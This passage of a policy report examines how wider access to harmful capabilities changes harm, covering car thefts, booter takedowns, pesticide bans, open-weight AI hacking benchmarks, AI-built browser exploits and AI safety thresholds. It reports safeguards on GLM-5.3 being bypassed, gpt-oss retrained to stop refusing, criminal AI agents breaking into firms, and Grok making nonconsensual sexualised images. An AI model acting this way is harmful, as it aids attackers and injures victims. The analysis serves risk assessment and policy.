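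Kia and Hyundai began offering an anti-theft software upgrade in February 2023, but by December 2024 Hyundai had installed it in only 41% of the eligible cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) finds 46% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars than for others. It also finds 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke into upgraded cars and then failed to start them.

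Theft claims for the eligible Hyundais fell by 71% from their peak in mid-2023. The upgrade's direct effect can explain only a small part of that, because making 41% of the cars 46% less likely to be stolen would reduce total thefts by about 19%. Claims also fell for cars without the upgrade. Thieves may have given up on both makes because they could no longer count on success, or the craze may have passed. Even after the fall, the eligible cars had about 10 or 11 theft claims a year per 1,000 insured, compared with fewer than three for cars of all makes.

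### Closing the shops that sell attacks

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks to people who could not carry one out themselves. Prices start at a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam, and many of them wrongly believe this is legal.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of all those operating. In May 2023 it seized another 11, nine of which had come back after the first seizure. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects using four separate records of attacks: two networks of decoy machines, alerts from a network security company, and the totals that booters publish to impress customers. For each record, they compared the number of attacks with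 the number they estimated from the trend and the season.

After the December seizures, attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. The May seizures had no clear effect in any of the four records.

The timing of these raids makes their effect harder to measure. Police tend to carry them out around Christmas, when gamers order more attacks, but attacks often dip at that time of year anyway. Two of the four records show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no raid. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. Some of them also helped the police prepare the operation, but that is unlikely to have led them to understate its success.

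Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, but the revived sites got 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Attacks recovered even though these businesses mostly did not, which suggests that customers went elsewhere. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both raids, and new small ones opened. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also tried at least one other, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

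An earlier raid, in December 2018, had a similar result. Police seized 15 web addresses, and attacks returned to their old level after a few weeks. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a booter whose owners had registered a spare address in advance. Three days after the seizure, it was among the million most visited sites in the world. The police had seized web addresses but not the misconfigured machines that booters use to amplify their traffic.

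A much cheaper measure seems to have done better for a while. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using one was a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. If the advertisements worked, they did so by making people less willing to use booters, since they did not remove anyone's access.

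The seizures may still have changed who buys attacks. Twenty-three of the December booters never reopened, and some owners advertised their code for sale or looked for legal programming jobs. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a success if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. That is a reasonable view if the aim is to keep teenagers from drifting into crime, but the change would help victims less if committed criminals order most of the attacks.

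### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world in the mid-1990s, and swallowing pesticides was the most common method. Many farming households kept highly toxic products at home. The government banned the most toxic class of pesticides in 1995 and another product in 1998.

In *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka*, Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues (2007) found that the country's suicide rate peaked at 47 per 100,000 people in 1995 and had halved by 2005. Sri Lanka had nearly 20,000 fewer suicides from 1996 to 2005 than in the ten years before. The study compares one country with its own past, so something other than the regulations could have caused the fall. Gunnell and colleagues checked unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war, and none followed the same pattern. Better hospital care could explain some of the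 decline.

People did switch, at first to another pesticide. *Influence of pesticide regulation on acute poisoning deaths in Sri Lanka* (Roberts et al., 2003) describes how a product that was still legal replaced the banned ones. Deaths linked to it rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998, when the government banned it as well, and then fell to three within three years. Meanwhile, hospitals admitted more people for pesticide poisoning than before, but a smaller share of them died. The bans evidently did not stop people from harming themselves, but they made those people more likely to survive.

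Switching to entirely different methods was rare. Between 2008 and 2011 the government withdrew three more products. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe et al., 2017) reports that pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if the bans caused all of that increase, it would offset only about 5% of the lives saved.

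### Why the effects differed so much

The number of people who already wanted to act limits what wider access can do. Many young men turned out to be willing to steal a car for fun if it was easy enough. By contrast, a software flaw in an obscure program may interest nobody, even if it is widely known. The number is hard to learn in advance because people rarely reveal that they would like to do something they can't. In May 2022, police in most American cities had no way to know how many residents would steal a Kia if they knew how.

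The effort left for newcomers matters at least as much. Anyone could download Mirai's code, but running a botnet still meant renting servers, setting up the software and competing for devices, and only a few dozen groups appear to have managed it. Booters remove all of that work by selling attacks. In the months after the December seizures, people tried to visit the seized booter sites from about 650,000 internet addresses. Some people had several addresses and many never bought an attack, but the total is still far larger than Mirai's 33 groups of control servers. Publishing a tool may widen access much less than turning it into a service that a beginner can use.

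Harm also depends on how quickly the targets are fixed. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after Mirai's operators began exploiting them, and the surge in infections faded within weeks. The Hyundai upgrade reached fewer than half the eligible cars in almost two years because every owner had to get it installed. Nobody could withdraw the method in either case. Restricting knowledge rarely works once it has spread, whereas Sri Lanka could restrict a physical product at the border.

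The booter raids and the pesticide bans had different results mostly because of how long the motive lasts compared with the time it takes to find another method. A customer who loses one booter can find another in minutes and will probably still want to win the game next week, so even a delay of a few days only postpones an attack on a game server. A suicidal crisis often passes quickly, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so the same delay can save a life.

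### From common harms to rare catastrophes

None of these multipliers applies to something like a man-made epidemic. Thefts of Kias rose sevenfold because of how many people wanted to go joyriding, which is unrelated to how many want to kill a million people. The car thieves also had only one obstacle left, whereas a biological attacker must complete the chain of steps that Sandberg and Nelson modelled, and making one step easy may help the attacker very little.

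These cases are also a biased sample, because people study the spread of a dangerous method when harm follows. If a video had shown how to steal a car that nobody wanted, economists would have had no rise in thefts to measure. The 18 software flaws have the same bias, since criminals were exploiting all of them before disclosure. A representative sample would include the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

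Still, these cases are evidence against the common argument that anyone determined enough will find a way. Few motives are stronger than the wish to die, and punishment cannot deter it, yet thousands of people in Sri Lanka lived because they did not have a particular pesticide at hand. If obstacles matter that much to people in despair, they probably also matter to some would-be mass murderers, even some in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

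The comparison works better for some attackers than for others. Someone who acts on impulse resembles the people whom the pesticide bans saved, while an organised group such as Aum Shinrikyo, which switched from anthrax to sarin, resembles the committed booter customer. Restricting one weapon is likely to stop the impulsive person but only to divert a group like Aum, perhaps to something less deadly. Mass-casualty biological attacks would take months of preparation, so impulsive people are probably a minority of those who could carry one out.

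Hacking with AI is a much closer match to these cases, because it involves many of the same criminals and targets. Attacks are also frequent enough to count, unlike catastrophes. Suppose wider access raised the average rate of devastating attacks from one every 100 years to one every 10. The chance of five years without an attack would be 95% at the old rate and 61% at the new one, so an observer could learn very little from five quiet years about whether the risk had grown tenfold. Rollins needed only months of police records to see what had happened to the Kias.

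## What has happened as AI capabilities reached more people?

By November 2026, anyone could download an AI model about as good at hacking as the strongest closed models of June. Criminals with almost no technical skill have used AI to break into businesses. It is less clear how much total harm has risen, because most figures measure what AI models can do or how many software flaws people have found, and hardly any count attackers. The effect is easier to see with fake sexual images. Users of a single website made millions of them around New Year 2026.

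### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Britain's AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model whose performance an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

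The low figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that need more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found the same match in its own tests.

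The high figure comes from a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. It also puts less weight on this result because it has only a few such networks.

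*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index from Epoch AI that combines scores from many hacking tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

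Epoch estimates a longer lag for open-weight models than AISI does, but much of the difference probably comes from using different end dates. Epoch's six to seven months runs from March and April to October, when Lee and Barry published. AISI's method would stop at GLM-5.3's release in August, which gives about four or five months.

In December AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held". Its main evidence was that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 from June. Moonshot offered Kimi as a service in October and as a download in November. Martin reports that on a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These samples are too small to show which model is better, but they make it unlikely that Kimi is far behind.

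In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. About four months later, a Chinese company was offering a model that did as well as Mythos on these tests.

Risk can rise even when the delay between closed and open-weight models stays the same, because each new open-weight model gives the public more capability. In July AISI did not know whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By autumn they had more or less done so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that in 2027 open-weight models will probably match the best closed models of late 2026.

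The delay also depends on the task. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a test in which Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, had to build attacks that take full control of a target. It failed in all 41 attempts, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Someone who needed that ability gained little from downloading Kimi K3, however well it did on other tasks.

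It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of four months for general ability in early 2026, which is shorter than its figure for hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and only four months behind in hacking.

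### What the delay leaves out

AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders and few defensive tools, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. The attacker also starts with some access to the network. A model that completes the attack might therefore fail against a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, whereas a determined criminal might.

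Access also depends on whether people have the hardware to run a model. The largest open-weight models need powerful hardware, which most people would have to rent. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Access therefore widens at least twice, first when a model's parameters are released and again when a home computer can run an equally capable model.

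Safeguards on open-weight models have done little to limit access to dangerous capabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison. AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards barely got in the way when it tested recent open-weight models.

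### Cheaper models and cheaper attacks

A model well below the frontier can still widen access if it is cheap. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by XBOW, a security company, from August 2026. Six months earlier, mid-tier models had struggled to complete moderately complex tasks on their own and had lost track during long ones. The newer models, including GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, could mostly handle such tasks.

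XBOW also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in XBOW's tests, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without seeing a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because an outside attacker usually can't see the code.

Low prices let users try repeatedly. AISI compared the costs of Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek, so one Opus run costs about as much as 44 DeepSeek runs. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of success at a harder task, 44 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 90% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may fail for the same reason each time. A defender who notices early failures can also block later attempts, but defenders cannot see the failures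 when an attacker practises offline.

Developers often publish a security fix in their code before the update reaches users, a delay known as the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

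The attacks worked on six recent versions of Firefox, which has over 200 million users. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that the model did this without human input, in an offline test environment, and that the same approach failed on Google's Chrome. A Russian news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says that each attack took 12 to 48 hours and that the failed attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000. It also says that every attack relied partly on an undisclosed flaw, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed it on 27 October. If the six attacks shared this flaw, they are less impressive than six separate successes would be.

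Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who relies on prompt updates. Criminals have often needed up to a week after a fix came out to build an attack, so people who updated quickly were fairly safe. Here the attack was ready before a fix was available to install. Mozilla can shorten that gap, and *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September.

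The $1,000 covers building the attack once. The attacker can then use it on any number of victims until the update arrives. Building such an attack previously took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. More people can now afford it, but the experiment involved no criminals, so it doesn't show how many of them will try. Lambert (2026) also points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker still has to set up the page and get people to visit it.

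### More attackers, or busier ones?

A rise in AI-assisted crime could come from more attackers, more attacks per attacker, or a higher success rate. Only a rise in the number of attackers points to wider access in the strict sense, and it is rarely clear from reports which of the three has changed.

*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group found that criminals and state-sponsored hackers increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Automation implies more attacks per attacker. According to the headline, groups that used to be weak can also carry out better attacks. Both could be true without any new criminals, although a group that can now do what only a state could do before is a new holder of that capability.

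Lawfare, an outlet covering law and security, describes one attacker who gave Anthropic's Claude vague requests and let it supply most of the technical work. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were no longer frontier models. Lawfare argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and that Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine, would now work just as well. If so, more people can already carry out easy attacks, and the four-to-seven-month delay matters mainly for difficult ones.

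Most crimes are probably easy to commit. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the theft of data from Uber in 2016. The two thieves used a program that tested leaked passwords and found more than 100,000 that worked. They sorted the organisations these belonged to by popularity, started with Uber, and had time to use only one other organisation's passwords before the police caught them. They didn't need to find a new flaw, and nearly all the other organisations escaped because two people could attack only so many.

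Sanabria concludes that companies with poor security have long owed much of their safety to a shortage of criminals. Herley and Florencio describe the opposite situation in phishing, where too many thieves chase the same victims. If easy targets are plentiful, each additional attacker adds about as much harm as the last, so total harm should grow roughly in proportion to the number of attackers.

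The best evidence of new attackers also comes through Sanabria. Cairn is a free program that takes a goal in plain language and uses AI models to pursue it. Some criminals forgot to secure their Cairn control pages, leaving them open to anyone on the internet. The consulting firm NorForge found these pages and read the instructions the criminals had given. Some were as short as "fetch credit cards", and Cairn then found credit cards by exploiting companies' easily avoidable security mistakes.

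The criminals spent $4.17 per target and roughly $50 per successful break-in, so about one attempt in 12 succeeded. A skilled hacker would have spent less per break-in, but skilled hackers' time is scarce. At $50 per break-in, a criminal can profit from attacking businesses that no expert would have bothered with.

These people seem to have been unable to attack anyone without the tool, so this is a clear case of wider access. But NorForge could see only criminals who had carelessly left their activity exposed. Unskilled criminals are bound to be overrepresented in that group, and nobody knows how many criminals NorForge missed.

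### Black October and the sceptics

So many critical software flaws came to light in late October 2026 that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert mentions flaws in GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code, and a flaw called PHP2Shell. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Security teams were reportedly strained.

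A rise in disclosed flaws doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks, because much of it may come from defenders, who have the same tools. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software after the company gave them early access to Mythos Preview. Counting rules have also changed. Braun and Kerschbaumer explain that Mozilla used to group some of the flaws it found itself under one catalogue number and now publishes a separate notice for each, so its total would rise even if it found the same number of flaws.

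Disclosures can still lead to attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a flaw multiplied once it became public, and AI makes it easier to turn a public flaw into a working attack. If researchers publish flaws faster than owners can install fixes, defenders' own discoveries temporarily give more people the means to attack. The strain on security teams might come from this, or only from having to fix so many flaws at once. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working.

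Hackers stole huge sums from cryptocurrency firms long before AI could help them, and we can't tell from one very large theft, such as the one from Binance, whether the number of thieves grew.

A few weeks earlier, Lambert had concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Lambert thought hacking would have increased faster, but without a sudden jump in risk. By the time of this assessment, GLM-5.3 had been free to download for over a month. It had about the ability that made Mythos Preview so alarming in April, yet there was little public sign that much had changed.

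After Black October, Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". Lambert also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the whole industry has to change how it handles software.

The argument is convincing against the prediction that the release would cripple essential services within weeks, but much weaker against the claim that crime is rising steadily. Criminals need time to adopt a tool, many victims never report an attack, and a 20% increase spread over thousands of small companies would make no headlines. Epoch AI describes a related argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, because OpenAI can ban people who misuse GPT-5.5, but nobody can ban people who misuse GLM-5.3.

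### Sexualised images

Fake sexual images of real people have spread in the same way over a longer period, and the number of victims makes it clearer that harm has grown. Skilled photo editors could always make them. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user began posting videos that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. Free software soon let other people do the same if they had a good graphics card, a large collection of photographs of the victim and some patience.

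DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, made a fake nude from a single photograph of a clothed woman. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies survived. The following year, the research company Sensity found a bot on the messaging service Telegram that also made fake nudes. By the end of July 2020, the bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

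Websites and phone apps then began offering to undress people in photos. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people. Together they had been downloaded about 700 million times, though the number of abusers is far smaller because many of the apps also have innocent uses. Anybody could now make in a minute an image that once took a specialist an evening, while the worst image a specialist could make had not become much worse.

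Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was built into his social network, X, so people could use it to edit pictures others had posted without finding a separate app. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of users began telling it to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or without clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly beneath the woman's original photo.

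*The New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Center's count included pictures of people in swimwear, and it did not check which images showed real people who had not agreed to them, so the number of victims is unknown, though it must be large.

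These figures also count images, not the people who made them, so three million images could come from three million users or from 3,000. A survey by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, comes closer to counting people. Of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, 2% admitted to making a fake nude of someone and 6% said somebody had made one of them. Nationally, 2% would be hundreds of thousands of young people, and some who had done it presumably didn't admit it.

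Access alone doesn't explain the surge on X. Grok had posted about 300,000 images in the nine days before it, by the *Times*'s count. The number rose roughly fourteenfold after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, much as thefts of Kias rose once the videos became popular. Many of these users could have found an undressing app months earlier, but X gave them a free tool, an audience and the example of other people doing it.

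Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission followed later that month. The British government said it would bring into force a law against creating such images and ban tools designed to make them.

X first limited Grok's public image editing to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters found in February that Grok still sometimes did so.

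## Do AI safety rules and tests measure access or only the peak?

AI safety rules and tests mostly measure the peak. AI companies and governments examine what a model can do much more carefully than they estimate how many people could do harm with it. Several company thresholds concern novices, but they depend on whether a novice could succeed with the model's help, not how many could. California's law covers only disasters above a certain size. European rules come closest to counting people, though the EU AI Act itself counts customers rather than potential attackers.

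### Company thresholds

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would require added safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns access. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. It expects the resulting harm to be more frequent attacks with known agents. The Critical threshold mainly concerns the peak. A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help. Full automation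 could also widen access, since the user would no longer need to be an expert.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking if it automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI worries that this would increase the volume of existing kinds of attack. The increase could come from more attackers or from more attacks by each one, and the threshold doesn't separate the two. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can on its own find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

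Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks as they stood in April 2026. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic's framework covered people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" for novel weapons. Google DeepMind's referred to "low to medium resourced actors". For hacking, Anthropic's described no attackers at all, and Google DeepMind's mentioned only well-resourced states. Four of the twelve, from Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, described no attackers in either field.

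None of these descriptions includes the number of such people, so a novice threshold is crossed only once, even if later AI models enable many more novices. In a hypothetical scenario from Righetti's model of bioterrorism, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. If a later AI model raised it to 55%, five times as many graduates could make one, but the AI model would cross no further threshold in OpenAI's framework unless it also met the Critical standard. It would still need the safeguards for High, but the threshold alone would not require stronger ones.

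OpenAI counts a familiar kind of harm as new if more people become able to cause it. It tracks an area of capability if the possible harm meets five criteria, including that it is "net new". Harm meets this criterion if existing tools could not cause it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A well-known attack would therefore meet it if amateurs became able to carry it out, or if its cost fell to a hundredth of what it was.

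However, the harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Murray and colleagues put the average damage from a ransomware attack on a mid-sized firm at about $0.8 million, so it would take 250,000 such attacks to cause $200 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition does not require one event to cause all the harm, and the company's concern about the volume of attacks suggests that it would count their combined damage. But OpenAI also requires the harm to be either felt immediately or impossible to remedy, which fits an epidemic better than a steady rise in crime.

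The framework also covers some changes in access to an existing model. If OpenAI publishes a model's parameters or lets users retrain it, the company has to reconsider its earlier assessment when that assessment no longer applies. The framework's examples don't include price cuts, although a lower price can also widen access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company will revise the framework. The changes it describes concern monitoring, security and model behaviour, and would not make the framework better at counting potential attackers.

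### What the laws count

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

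The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. Ten thousand separate ransomware attacks at $0.8 million each would cost $8 billion, but each would fall far below the threshold. Most would also fail the oversight test, because a criminal who directs an AI tool is overseeing it. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. A model that only repeated textbook passages would be exempt, but one that helped a novice correct each mistake probably would not.

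Access still matters under SB 53, because a risk depends on how likely the incident is. If a million more people could make a biological weapon, it would be more likely that one of them would kill over 50 people. The law therefore covers the danger that wider access will lead to a single disaster, but not the danger that it will lead to many small crimes that together do as much harm.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's compliance document uses similar figures, defining systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI also has a second standard, its Preparedness Framework, which sets a much higher threshold for harm but doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident.

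New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill lacked the single-incident wording of California's law, which would have left more room to argue that a model's harms should be added together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought its definitions close to California's.

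The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Koessler and colleagues explain, a model falls into this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and its criteria include the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there, and the Commission can also consider the number of registered end users.

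The number of registered users measures a model's reach, but not how many people could do harm with it. The count would include ten thousand accountancy firms but miss ten thousand criminals running downloaded copies of an open-weight model, who would not need to register.

The computing threshold has the opposite problem. Because algorithms keep improving, the first model with a dangerous capability may take well over 10^25 operations to train, while a later model that is just as capable and much cheaper to copy takes fewer. The threshold is therefore more useful for identifying the leading models than for tracking a capability as it spreads.

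The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with access most directly. It describes weapons and hacking risks in terms of both lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact, and it lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the factors that can affect risk. But it doesn't specify how many potential attackers would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards, and developers have little data for estimating that number.

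### Why capability stands in for risk

Capability became the usual measure because a company can test it before release. An evaluator can give a model 200 biology questions and count the correct answers. But nobody can test everyone who might use the model, or rely on them to say whether they want to start an epidemic.

Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on training compute, capability and risk. Training compute is the easiest to measure but the furthest removed from harm, so they would use it only to select models for closer examination. Capability is a better guide, and they would use it to decide when a model needs more safeguards. Ideally, they would limit risk itself, for example with a rule that a release must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a few percentage points. But they consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for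 that, and recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds.

They acknowledge that risk also depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and on how well prepared society is. Leaving these factors out can make the rules too strict as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company may set its thresholds too strictly if it considers only whether a disaster is possible, and not how likely it is.

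Limits on risk can also miss the effect of wider access if they don't cap the total. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once per billion flight-hours. If airlines flew ten times as many hours, this standard would allow ten times as many such failures. Similarly, a limit on each AI model's risk would allow total risk to rise as the number of models grew.

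Regulators in other industries often use a graph that would show the effects of both wider access and a higher peak. It plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. If more people gained a capability, the curve would rise, because attacks of every size would become more frequent. If the peak rose, the curve would extend to the right, to death tolls that were previously impossible. An AI regulator could use the same graph, but the estimates in it would be very uncertain.

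Raman and colleagues broadened their definition of intolerable risk for a related reason. Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of dangerous capabilities. After consulting other experts, they added harms that build up gradually as people rely on AI in important areas. Their examples are job losses and discrimination, but the same reasoning would also apply to large numbers of attackers.

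### Small steps from a moving baseline

Developers of open-weight models often rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that one release adds beyond what existing tools allow. This is a sensible basis for a single decision, because if a free model already enables the same people to carry out an attack, withholding another model that is no better doesn't protect anyone.

The problem is that each release becomes one of the existing tools that developers compare the next release to. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out an attack, and developers release ten models one after another, each of which increases the number of people who can by 10%.

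| Release | People able to act | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1,464 | 10% | 46% |
| 7 | 1,949 | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 2,594 | 10% | 159% |

Each release adds only 10% to the number of people with access, but ten releases multiply that number by about 2.6 (1.1^10). If the newcomers resemble the original 1,000 and nothing else changes, expected harm rises by the same factor. A rule that blocked any release adding more than 20% would allow all ten, while a rule that capped the total at double its starting level would block the eighth.

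A fixed baseline avoids this problem, and OpenAI uses one when it compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021. Its rules on safeguards are more flexible. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but a series of small relaxations could each pass the risk test and still add up to a meaningful increase, just as the releases in the table add up although each adds only 10%.

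A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Many freely available models may now be much more helpful than the tools of 2021, so a developer that withheld a model only because it beat the 2021 baseline might give up the model's benefits without making anyone safer. A regulator therefore needs to know both how much risk a release adds and how much the total risk has already grown.

### The gpt-oss test

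In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first considered whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

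In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to solve relevant problems using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges of the kind used in security competitions.

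On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the model retrained on biology beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser.

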